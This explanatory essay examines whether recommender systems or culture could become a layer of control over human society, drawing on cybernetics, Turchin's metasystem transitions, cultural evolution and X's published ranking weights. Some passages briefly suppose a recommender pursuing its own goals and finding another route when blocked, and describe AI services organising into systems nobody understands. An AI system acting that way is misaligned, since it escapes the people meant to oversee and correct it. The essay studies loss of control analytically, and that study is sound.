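# Could culture or recommendation algorithms become a layer of control over human society?

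## What the question asks and what would count as control

When a person opens a video app, a clip starts to play before they have chosen anything. A recommender system, or recommender, chose it. This algorithm selects the items a given person will see from a large set and orders them into a feed. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute on how platforms rank content, that the set sometimes contains billions of items. A feed is chronological if it shows the newest items first, and algorithmic if a recommender sorts it. The app records whether the person watches the clip to the end or swipes it away after two seconds, and this record helps determine the next clip.

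In this exchange, the recommender steers one person's attention for perhaps a minute. It selects the few items, out of everything available, that the person can accept or refuse, but it cannot make them watch.

European law defines the term more broadly. The Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or to set its order or prominence, including in search results. Read literally, that includes sorting by date. The narrower sense is more useful for a question about control, because sorting by date gives the operator much less influence over what users see.

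Most large platforms rank content by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. According to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok's two key measures are time spent and retention (whether users keep coming back), and X's targets are likes, reposts and replies. Engagement measures what people do, which can differ from what they approve of. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike those posts.

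Culture is harder to define. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) trace how the word, which once meant the way of life of a particular people, came to cover values, practices, norms, symbols and tools. Some scholars now use it for the sum of human experience, and others think culture is impossible to measure. The question is easier to examine with a narrower definition, in which culture is information that people acquire from one another and that affects how they behave. This includes recipes, swear words, funeral customs and beliefs about vaccines, but not a craving for sugar. Culture in this sense evolves, because people alter what they copy, pass it on, and copy some things more than others. Recommenders now influence that process because they affect who gets to copy what from whom.

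Some writers argue that evolution stacks one level of control on another, and the cybernetician Valentin Turchin called each such step a metasystem transition. In their view, culture is the level that steers human thought, and computers that choose what people see could become the level that steers culture. A layer of control, on this view, is a system that steers other systems that are already steering something.

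### Three readings of the claim

The claim could be about people using recommenders to steer society. For example, an owner might tell engineers to promote one kind of post, or a government might tell a platform to demote another, and the public shifts in the direction they wanted. The recommender is then a tool, as a newspaper or radio station can be.

The question could also be about steering that nobody intends. Suppose a company ranks clips to increase viewing time, and the ranking favours certain kinds of clip. The people who make clips notice and produce more of those kinds, and over some years manners or politics could shift in a direction that no one at the company chose. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how recommenders can influence social norms and amplify particular cultural trends by favouring some content and connections over others. The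 article adds that people also select among algorithms, so human preferences shape the algorithms in turn. Both are claims about what can happen, and the size of either effect has to be measured.

Or the systems might pursue goals of their own. Such a recommender would keep working toward an outcome that no person had set, and would find another way to reach it if someone blocked the first.

Each of these needs its own evidence, though much of the public argument about algorithms does not distinguish between them. A leaked instruction to promote a politician would show that an owner tried to steer the public, but not whether the attempt worked or whether the software has any aims. An experiment in which a feed changes its users' opinions establishes an effect without establishing that anyone wanted it. If researchers found a recommender changing its users' tastes to collect more clicks, that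 would be a finding about optimisation and would not show that an owner could swing an election.

### Influence and control

Anything that changes what happens has influence. A wet summer influences the harvest and a hit song influences what people hum, but neither the weather nor the song controls anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It shortens this to "set and get goals". Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. A person who hopes to win the lottery without cheating has a physically possible goal but can't achieve it reliably, and a lucky win would not count as control.

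The definition separates the entity, which sets the goal, from the system, which the entity uses to reach it. If an owner steers society through a feed, the owner is the entity and the recommender is part of the system. If a recommender has its own goals, it is an entity too. Chin and colleagues allow an AI to count as an entity if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, without requiring proof that it is conscious.

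Control is also specific to a goal. Chin and colleagues express this with a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns yes or no. An entity is in control of g if it has some system s available for which the function returns yes. A platform might therefore control how long people watch but not what they come to believe, even while it influences their beliefs a good deal.

Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, and they let an observer infer a goal from behaviour where nobody has stated one, as when they attribute to the field of mathematics the goal of discovering mathematical truths. If observers infer goals carelessly, every steady effect counts as control, even a river's flow to the sea. A sensible safeguard is to check whether something detects and corrects departures from the usual result. If so, it is reasonable to speak of a goal.

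A more radical objection is that nobody controls a society. Chin and colleagues discuss two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that a social system reproduces itself by its own logic, so an outsider can disturb it but never command it. Watson and Brezovec recommend gentler methods, such as observing a system and shaping its conditions, and Chin and colleagues answer that these are close to what their own paper means by control. The reply seems right, but it weakens the standard for control, which then includes steering by incentives that often fails.

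People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, which matters for the reading in which nobody intends the result. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The courts become worse at reaching their own goals, even though the software hasn't taken control of anything.

### A thermostat and a school teacher

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control. First, the entity must be able to set and re-set goals. Second, its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, the system needs requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Fourth, the goals of any subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

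Suppose an office manager wants to keep the temperature within two degrees of 20°C. The manager sets that goal and can change it, say by turning the dial down for the weekend. The thermostat cannot, so strictly speaking the manager is the one in control. The control loop works by having a sensor read the temperature and a switch compare the reading with the setting, then turn the heater on or off. The next reading picks up the heater's effect. Capacity can fall short because the heater is too weak for a blizzard, or because the sensor takes a reading only once a year. Alignment is hardly an issue in a device with a single goal, but it becomes one as soon as someone installs an air conditioner with its own thermostat set to 17°C. Both machines then work perfectly but counteract each other all day.

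A teacher who wants a class to master the year's curriculum has the same four needs in a messier form. She sets goals and revises them, giving fractions another week when half the class fails a test on them. She senses what pupils have learned through questions and tests, and intervenes through explanations and assignments. She needs variety, because a teacher with only one way of explaining fractions will lose every pupil it does not suit. She is also part of her own system, since her beliefs and temperament affect how well her methods work.

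Alignment is the hard part, because pupils set their own goals and a teacher cannot change them directly. She can change the pupils' incentives through marks, praise and rules. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that treats its drivers in the same way, using constraints and bonuses instead of constant direction. The company is concerned only with drivers' goals that interact with its own, so it has no reason to care whether a driver learns the guitar after work.

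Control here comes in degrees. A teacher who gets 28 of 30 pupils through the curriculum has more control than one who gets 15 through, with no natural threshold between them. Control also exists at different levels, so a school can ensure that teachers cover the curriculum without controlling any sentence of the lesson. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, a shepherd with a dog moves the flock without controlling each sheep at every moment. Tighter control at a lower level can even weaken control at a higher one, as when a firm supervises its researchers so closely that they stop finding good solutions. A layer of control over culture would therefore not need to control any particular person, and a person's sense of choosing freely is weak evidence that no such layer exists.

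### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Variety is the number of distinct possibilities. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states that the more different actions a control system can take, the more different disturbances it can compensate for.

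Suppose the weather can leave an unheated room at any of eight temperatures: 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20°C. The heater has a fixed number of settings, each of which adds a fixed number of degrees. The manager wants the room to be the same temperature all year, knows the weather, and picks the best setting every day.

| Settings available (degrees added) | Temperatures the room still ends up at | Number of outcomes |
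|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 8 |
| 0, 8 | 14, 16, 18, 20 | 4 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 18, 20 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 20 | 1 |

The number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, provided that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same. With eight kinds of weather and two heater settings, there will be at least four possible room temperatures, however the manager chooses between the settings. If the counts are measured in bits (their base-2 logarithms), the division becomes a subtraction. Three bits of weather minus one bit of heater settings leaves at least two bits, or four temperatures.

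Principia Cybernetica Web includes a term that popular versions of the law leave out. The full law is V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of responses, and K is buffering, the variety that disappears without any response. If good insulation reduces the eight kinds of day to four before the heater does anything, K is 1 bit, and the heater's two settings now leave only two temperatures. So a controller does not always need as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium, for example, can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poison in quite a complicated world.

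Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will actually do. Ashby's law concerns effective variety. A heater locked at half power has the intrinsic variety to cope with a blizzard but lacks the effective variety.

### The four tests for a recommender

We can assess goals by asking who sets them, whether that party can change them, and whether they concern culture. "Keep people watching" is a goal about viewing time. A company that reliably achieves it, and shifts a country's tastes in the process, controls viewing time but only influences taste.

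A control loop would need something that senses the state of a culture, not just a stream of clicks, and adjusts the ranking in response. Choosing the adjustment would also require a model good enough to predict its effects. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that AI models are measuring a culture's present state more and more precisely but forecasting its course less well, because the models now act inside the culture they describe. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, though the comparison is an analogy, not a derivation. If they are right, anyone trying to control a culture would find it harder to predict where it is heading, even with more precise measurements of its current state.

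A catalogue of billions of items has great intrinsic variety, but items that the ranking rule never brings near the top of anyone's feed add nothing to its effective variety. Anyone trying to move a culture in a chosen direction also faces disturbances from parents, schools, wars, rival apps and whatever people say to each other at work.

Recommenders could form one layer of control over a society only if their objectives, and the goals of the people and companies involved, were compatible wherever they interact. According to Moehring and colleagues, a single platform may run separate recommenders for its main feed, advertisements, suggested accounts and notifications, and may design them for different objectives. The company rewards the teams that build them for short-term gains in usage, whatever it says about the long term. Creators, users and competing companies also have their own goals.

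## The theory that life, thought and culture form levels of control

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) tries to explain the whole course of evolution, from the first cells to modern science, by one kind of event, the metasystem transition. Valentin Turchin was a Soviet physicist and computer scientist. A leading Soviet publishing house accepted his manuscript but dropped it because of his dissident activities, so the book first appeared in New York.

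In Turchin's account, every organism has a part that carries out its most advanced form of control. A transition happens when evolution multiplies systems of that kind and joins them under a new part that controls them all, forming a metasystem. In the chapter *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, Turchin also defines a transition by function, as the highest existing activity, A, coming under the control of a new kind of activity, B. He writes this as "control of A = B".

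Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn give an army as a simple example in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*. Conscripts can already walk, carry things and follow their own plans, and the army adds a chain of command that directs these abilities.

Turchin also claims that a controller starts to form while there are still few units to control, and that the units then multiply because the controller has made more of them useful. He calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level. For example, extra muscle cells are of little use to an animal that cannot coordinate them.

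### From movement to culture

*Control of position = movement.* A cell that cannot move itself ends up wherever the water takes it. Cilia and flagella, the hair-like and whip-like structures on some cells, let a cell change its position. Turchin says this movement is at first unrelated to what is happening around the cell.

Control of movement is irritability, meaning that movement now depends on a stimulus. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Irritability* gives the example of the hydra, a tiny freshwater animal that squeezes itself into a ball when pricked with a needle.

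Turchin (1991) describes the complex reflex as the control of irritability. A network of nerve cells now lies between the stimulus and the muscles, so the response depends on the animal's goal as well as its surroundings. Turchin calls this the stage of the ant, because an ant's behaviour is elaborate but its programmes are fixed at birth.

*Associating* is the control of reflexes, which experience can now change. A dog that always hears a whistle when food arrives will eventually salivate at the whistle alone.

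In Turchin's theory, thinking is the control of associating. A dog can associate only things that its experience has put together. Turchin describes a dog that knows a bench can be moved and will jump over a fence if somebody puts the bench beside it. The dog will not think of dragging the bench there unless someone has taught it to. A person who needs to drive in a nail but has no hammer can think of using a bronze bust of Napoleon, even if nothing has ever linked the bust with a hammer before.

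Turchin's main evidence for the step "control of thinking = culture" is language. He imagines a scout watching enemies go in and out of a cave. The scout can keep track of three or four people without help, but if 25 go in and 13 or 14 come out, he can't picture the difference. He can keep count with fingers, pebbles or number words. Other people worked out those words and taught them to him, so he can think something he couldn't have thought alone. Turchin argues that culture also changes what people want, because a society's norms can make them dislike what once pleased them.

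Turchin therefore describes society as a "super-being", with culture as part of its physiology. He denies that any higher being is building society out of people, because everything a society has came from the creative work of individuals. But he also thinks a person's distinctly human actions follow the logic of society's development, whether or not they realise it.

### The global brain

In the last chapter of his book, Turchin placed critical thinking above culture, and science above critical thinking, and called for scientific control of society as a whole. He expected people to eventually connect their nervous systems directly, with a higher system controlling the joined network. He thought individual minds would then probably merge into a single consciousness that need never die, a prospect he found attractive.

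He also thought that totalitarian states achieve unity by destroying the individual creativity that a society depends on, and are doomed to decay. People's desires were already being manipulated when he wrote, and he feared that humanity might end up in a perfectly stable society in which everyone felt happy and nothing developed. As a safeguard, he proposed that no control structure should ever be the highest one permanently. He also advised preserving as many alternatives as possible, so that humanity could go back if it had taken a wrong turn.

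Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist who developed the theory with Turchin and Joslyn, described the next level in more familiar terms, as a global brain. The global brain is a metaphor for the intelligent network of the planet's people and the technologies that connect them, which would act as the nervous system of a worldwide society. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) observed that the web had stopped being a passive store of information. *Return to Eden?* (Heylighen, 2013) argues that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and their devices, with no single AI system at its centre.

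Heylighen saw this mostly as a gain, as titles such as *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (Heylighen, 2002) suggest. According to Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin, a metasystem transition increases the freedom of the system as a whole, but Principia Cybernetica Web's *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition* adds that it decreases the freedom of the parts. Both can be true, since an army can do things that no conscript could do alone, even though its conscripts can no longer decide when to get up. If people are the parts, a gain for the global brain is little evidence that they would be better off.

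The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) has a similar but more pessimistic view. She argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain network. She worries that AI services from different companies could organise themselves into larger systems that nobody understands, and that methods for making a single AI safe would not work on those systems.

### How culture can steer people with nobody in charge

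Culture can affect what people do without a super-being or a global brain. Research on cultural evolution explains this effect by the variation, transmission and selection of what people copy. If a cook leaves out an ingredient and enough people prefer the shorter recipe, the dish changes across a region without anyone deciding that it should.

People also use rules of thumb for choosing whom to copy. One is conformity, which in this field means being disproportionately likely to copy the majority. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed it mathematically in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and a simple version of their analysis shows that it can have a powerful effect.

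Suppose 60% of a town follows some custom, and every member of the next generation looks at three people at random and does what most of them do, whether or not the custom is any good. If p is the share of people who follow the custom, the chance that at least two of the three follow it is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.6 that is 0.648, so the custom rises from 60% to about 65% in one generation. After five generations it reaches 97%. If it had started at 40%, the same rule would have reduced it to 3% in the same time.

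The custom can spread even if it is deadly. If it kills one in ten of its followers before anyone can copy them, deaths reduce its share of the town from 60% to 57%, but copying then raises it to 61%. After nine generations, 99% of the town follows it. A custom this harmful would die out if it started at 50%, so something else has to make it common first.

Prestige is one candidate. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) that people defer to those with admired skills to learn from them. Copying everything a successful person does is sensible when it is hard to tell which habits led to the success. A young hunter who copies the best hunter in the village this way will learn the right way to set a trap, but may also pick up a useless ritual or a drinking habit.

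Harm that takes years to appear is particularly hard to learn from. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives as part of mourning, and the practice spread kuru, a fatal brain disease whose symptoms could take decades to develop. Many Fore blamed sorcery, a reasonable guess for people who had no way to connect an illness with a funeral long ago. The custom persisted although it was killing the people who practised it, mostly women and children.

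Markets and bureaucracies steer people just as impersonally, and much faster. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, make this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Familiar-Looking Monster* (2023), an essay for *The Economist*. Some people in AI compare language models to the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Farrell and Shalizi reply that people have lived among such monsters for centuries. A market condenses the scattered knowledge of millions into prices. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, and people on another continent drink less coffee without hearing about the frost. A bureaucracy condenses people's lives into categories on a form and treats them accordingly. Markets and bureaucracies can bring enormous benefits, but they can also ruin people whom nobody meant to harm.

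The economist Glen Weyl holds a related view. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks superintelligence, understood as a collective system that regulates itself, has existed for thousands of years.

If Farrell and Shalizi are right, then to form a new level of control, computers would have to steer culture in some way that markets and bureaucracies do not already. Being vast and hard to understand would not be enough.

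### Where computers enter cultural evolution

In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann, Bonnefon and colleagues argue that computers now take part in the variation, transmission and selection of culture all at once. They define machine culture as culture that machines transmit or generate.

Cultural variation used to come from people, apart from accidents, but programs now produce some of it too. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and made a move in the second game that expert commentators first took for a mistake. Professionals have since adopted openings that they learned from Go programs. Transmission changes when someone asks a chatbot, instead of an aunt, how to write a condolence letter. Recommenders affect selection by influencing what people come across, since people can copy only what they have come across.

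Printing presses already transmitted culture and editors already selected it, but presses did not compose the books and editors did not choose a different front page for every reader. The account also fits poorly with the idea of stacked levels of control, because the machines it describes work within culture, alongside people who still invent, teach and choose, and the programs learn from what people have made.

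### Proposals that put computers on the next level

In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp describe the major steps in evolution as new ways to store and copy information, including DNA and language, and argue that digital technology could bring another such step. They estimate that the world's digital storage in 2014 held about 500 times as much information as the genomes of everyone alive. Biological and digital information, they suggest, might compete through natural selection or combine into a superorganism whose parts divide the work with little conflict.

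The quantity of stored data is weak evidence for either outcome, because a million copies of a holiday video take up more space than a genome but don't control anything. The paper's better evidence is that digital information is copied accurately and some of it spreads more than the rest, but this is also true of printed books.

In his essay *Childhood's End* (2019), the historian of technology George Dyson argues that search engines started as maps of human knowledge and have begun to control human thought, with nobody in control of them. His clearest example is traffic. When enough drivers follow the same live map, the map changes the traffic it measures, and the drivers' phones then report the new traffic back to it.

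The example contains a working loop of sensing and response, and the company behind the map may well achieve its goal of shorter journeys. It may also fill a quiet street with cars, which nobody intended. Dyson's essay doesn't distinguish between these two effects. A company can control journey times without controlling a city, and a search engine can answer questions reliably without controlling what its users think.

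In *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality between Humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks the more precise question of whether a person and an AI system could become a single evolutionary individual. Mitochondria, which supply most of a human cell's energy, are a precedent. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they now pass from mother to child with the rest of the cell.

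Natural selection can act on human-AI pairs only if they show heritable variation in fitness, meaning that the pairs differ from one another, new pairs resemble the pairs they came from, and the differences affect how many new pairs each one leaves. Using an AI every day does not by itself meet these conditions. A farmer depends on a tractor, but his children do not inherit a slightly altered copy of it that affects how many children they have.

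Rainey thinks that society could supply the missing conditions from outside, which he calls scaffolding. For instance, parents might give a newborn a copy of the AI that had adapted to them over their lives. Suppose two versions of the AI start out equally common, but users of one have 10% more children, perhaps because it gives better medical advice. If children always receive their parents' version, that version will have 72% of users after ten generations. If children instead pick an assistant from an app store when they grow up, the advantage is lost each generation, and selection cannot act on pairs of humans and AIs.

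Ten human generations take about 250 years, but software companies replace their models within months. They also give the same model to millions of people, so human-AI pairs vary little. An AI that remembers its user could restore some variation, but a company can still change every copy overnight. Rainey's conditions could be met, but present-day chatbots do not meet them.

Rainey and Michael Hochberg develop the idea in *Could Humans and AI Become a New Evolutionary Individual?* (2025), arguing that growing dependence could eventually expose humans and AI to selection as a unit. Selection would then favour whatever helped the pair to multiply, whether or not it was good for the person. People would lose a serious degree of independence, but this would not give the AI control over them, just as a mitochondrion does not control the cell it lives in.

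### Whether "control" means the same thing at each step

Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, found two meanings of "control" in the theory he had helped to develop. In the weak sense, one system controls another if it restricts what the other can do. In the strong sense, something stays steady despite disturbances that ought to change it. A valley controls a rolling ball weakly, because the ball always ends up at the bottom. Under strong control, the ball would stay halfway up the slope even as the valley changed shape. Joslyn favoured the strong sense for the control that a metasystem transition creates, because under the weak sense every stable thing in the universe would count as controlled.

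Turchin's sequence does not meet that standard throughout.

| New level | What it does to the level below | Does it hold something steady? |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Lets the cell's position change | No |
| Irritability | Makes movement depend on a stimulus | Only if moving removes the stimulus |
| Complex reflex | Makes the response depend on a goal | Yes, if the animal corrects its errors |
| Associating | Lets experience change the reflexes | Not by itself |
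| Thinking | Lets a person combine ideas freely | Yes, when the person pursues a plan |
| Culture | Supplies ideas and norms | Sometimes, where people enforce a norm |

The first step does not fit even the weak sense, because a cell that can swim has more possible positions than one that cannot. Turchin also changed his mind about a central example, the joining of cells into a body. His book treats it as a purely structural change that his equations cannot describe, but his later page with Joslyn calls it the classic metasystem transition.

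Turchin has a good reply, which is that each transition takes something that outside conditions used to fix and makes it variable, so that trial and error can work on it. This describes all six steps, in which position becomes variable first, then movement, and eventually thought. But it makes "control" mean something like "opening up to change", and a level of control in that sense may not be able to set a goal and reach it.

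### Whether culture has goals

Some parts of culture correct departures from a standard. If a village shames anyone who skips a funeral, attendance will recover after a few people stay away. The villagers notice the absences and act on them, so it is reasonable to say they control attendance.

Conformity looks similar, but no one has to be aiming for a particular outcome. In the town where everyone copies the majority of three people, a custom that 90% of people follow returns towards 100% after a small loss. If a war or a new fashion pushes it below 50%, the same copying rule drives it towards 0%. The custom behaves like Joslyn's ball in a valley, but with two valleys, at 0% and 100%, and a ridge between them.

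A defender of the theory could answer that selection can build goals without a designer. Joslyn gives the example of a simple sea creature living between warm water above and cold water below. It can be too hot, too cold or comfortable, and in each state it can go up, go down or stay put. That allows 27 possible rules of behaviour, of which only three keep it comfortable. Creatures with the wrong rules died, so the survivors follow a right one that nobody chose for them. Similarly, societies whose norms kept them together may have outlasted others, so that surviving cultures contain working methods for keeping order.

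Selection could plausibly have produced levels of control in villages, religions and firms, because there have been many of each and many have failed. It can't explain a global brain in the same way, because there is only one planet-wide society. Rainey's proposal avoids this problem because it involves human-AI pairs, and there could be billions of those for selection to act on.

### Whether the sequence predicts anything

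The sequence fits several different outcomes, so it does not predict any of them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* claims that extending it gives a first glimpse of the future, but people who extend it, or start from similar ideas, see different things. Turchin saw science and then joined nervous systems, Heylighen saw a network of people and devices, and Gillings and his co-authors saw either a superorganism or a competition.

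The law of branching growth comes closer to a real prediction, because under this law the controlled units should multiply once a controller appears. Whether recommenders fit the law depends on what the units are. If they are people, the population should surge, but world population growth has slowed from about 2% a year when Turchin was writing to less than 1%. The law seems to fit much better if the units are videos and posts. A test would therefore have to specify the units before counting them.

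Turchin could fairly say that his theory is mainly a way to organise the past. In the foreword to Turchin's book, the historian Loren Graham notes that Turchin accepted Darwinian trial and error and saw no goals in evolution. On that view, evolution need not produce a level above culture, and there is no special reason to expect computers to be that level.

Principia Cybernetica Web places computers below their human users. In Turchin and Joslyn's account, a mechanical calculator does arithmetic, a stored program controls the arithmetic, and a translator for a language such as Fortran produces the program, each adding a level. Joslyn also argues that the goals of an artificial controller are really those of its designers. Both ideas are harder to apply to a recommender, because its user and the company that designed it may want different things.

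## How a recommender decides what people see

A recommender has to turn whatever users and companies want from a feed into a ranked list of posts, leaving out millions of others. Large platforms do this in much the same steps. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its main feed, For You, so readers can follow each step in a real system.

### From millions of posts to a few dozen

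Scoring every post for every user would take too long, so a recommender first gathers a smaller set of candidates. X (2026) describes two sources in the guide to its May release. A store called Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. A neural network called Phoenix searches for posts from other accounts.

Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and each post into another list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so a post gets a high total if its large numbers are in the same places as the user's. If the lists had only two entries, one for football and one for cooking, a user with (0.9, 0.1) and a post about a cup final with (0.8, 0) would give a total of 0.72. A soup recipe with (0, 0.9) would give 0.09, so Phoenix would fetch the football post. Real lists are much longer.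 The small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers, and nobody decides what each number stands for, because the network learns that from past behaviour.

The sources supply a few thousand posts per request, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in August 2026. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts they have already seen, and anything from accounts they have blocked or muted.

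A second part of Phoenix then uses the user's recent likes, replies and other actions to predict what the user would do with each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It produces a probability for each action the user might take. The May guide lists 15 such actions, including liking, replying, expanding a photo, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The blogger counted about sixty predictions in the August code.

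The recommender combines the predictions into a single score for each post, sorts the posts by score, and adjusts the order for variety. X's system picks 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, needed because a last check removes posts with things like spam and gore. The system then inserts advertisements, and sometimes moves ordinary posts so that the advertisements appear only beside suitable ones.

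The app logs what the user does with the posts it shows. New actions soon enter the user's history, so someone who has just watched three videos about sourdough may be shown a fourth. On X, though, refreshing within three minutes can bring back posts from the same scored batch. Retraining the network takes longer. Engineers run it on past cases, compare its predictions with what users did, and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. If the network gave each post in a large batch a 10% chance of a like and users liked only 4% of them, retraining lowers those predictions.

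The log contains no reactions to posts that people never saw, so a recommender that showed only the posts with the highest predictions would collect little data on any others. X's August code therefore occasionally lifts a post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place.

### What a recommender can sense

In an earlier release of its code, X separated explicit signals, such as likes and replies, from implicit ones, such as profile visits and clicks. Implicit signals matter because many people scroll for an hour without tapping anything. X also predicts how many seconds a user will spend on a post. A long pause may mean that the post interested the user, or that they put the phone down.

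All these signals come from behaviour inside the app. The app does not record whether the user later regrets the time they spent on it, changes their mind after thinking about an argument for a week, or treats a neighbour differently because of something they saw. X can record that someone copied a link to a post, but not that a friend later told them in person that the post was nonsense.

Anger causes particular trouble because furious and grateful responses both count as replies. A Stanford-led study found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

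Users have some ways to correct these mistakes. They can press "not interested" or answer an occasional survey, for which X's code reserves 12th place in the feed. A company can use a survey to ask about regret directly, but it hears only from people willing to respond, and their answers affect the feed only if the company uses them in ranking.

This loop also doesn't measure the state of a culture, since each of Phoenix's predictions concerns one viewer and one post. X could use its logs to track how a slang word or a political idea spreads, but its ranking system can run without that information.

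### The scoring formula

Recommenders usually combine their predictions with a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

If the weights are points, with one for a like and ten for a reply, the score is the average number of points a post would earn from users like this one. This holds even if the people who like a post also tend to reply to it.

In an invented example, post A, a photo of a puppy, has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B, a complaint about cyclists, has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply.

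| Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 | B |

The user and the predictions are the same in both rows. If a like has a weight of 1, B ranks above A when a reply's weight is more than 1.5, and below A when it is less. The order depends only on the ratio of the two weights.

The weights are therefore a choice of goal. A better neural network would give more accurate probabilities, but even perfect predictions wouldn't determine whether a reply should count as much as one like or ten. Somebody has to decide that, and X stores the decision in a configuration file.

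### The weights X published

On 13 August 2026, X added its working weights to the public code. Most of the values below are listed in Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and the value for viewing time comes from the blogger's reading of the code. Social Media Today reports the same four negative weights, rounded.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying a link to the post | 20 |
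| Replying, quoting, or sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

On X, a reply has ten times the weight of a like, as in the second row of the invented example, so the complaint about cyclists would outscore the puppy by 0.27 to 0.10.

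Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Some readers missed this, divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to explain the mistake. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight would make it irrelevant. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012.

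The penalty can still change which post ranks higher. If the complaint about cyclists also had a 0.1% chance of drawing a report, it would lose 0.234 points and fall to 0.036, well behind the puppy. X's formula therefore rewards posts that start arguments, unless people are too likely to report them.

X also tried to stop organised groups from exploiting reports. According to the blogger Antipov, the ranking system counts a report only if the post appeared in the reporting user's home feed. A group that opens a link from a chat and reports the post together should therefore have less effect on its ranking. Antipov cautions that mass reports could still affect moderation or other systems outside the ranking formula.

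The recommender then adjusts the sum using several rules that engineers set by hand. One stops a busy account from filling the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, and the nth is multiplied by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, which gives 0.625 for the second post and about 0.44 for the third. Another rule multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author. If the complaint about cyclists is its author's third post in the ranking and the user does not follow that author, the two discounts reduce its score from 0.27 to about 0.09. The puppy post then ranks higher if it comes from an account the user follows.

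The discount of 0.75 also applies to replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow. When two users follow each other, X raises the weight of a reply to an original post from 5 to 20, which strongly favours posts likely to start a conversation between acquaintances. X's goal is hard to sum up in a single phrase such as "maximise engagement", because the formula favours some kinds of engagement over others, by amounts that depend on who wrote the post.

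The relative weights of likes, reposts and replies also change over time. Twitter's 2023 release included a formula in which a like was worth half a repost and a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In the 2026 weights, a like is still worth half a repost, but a reply is worth only five reposts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms change such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since publishing it.

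### What the published code leaves out

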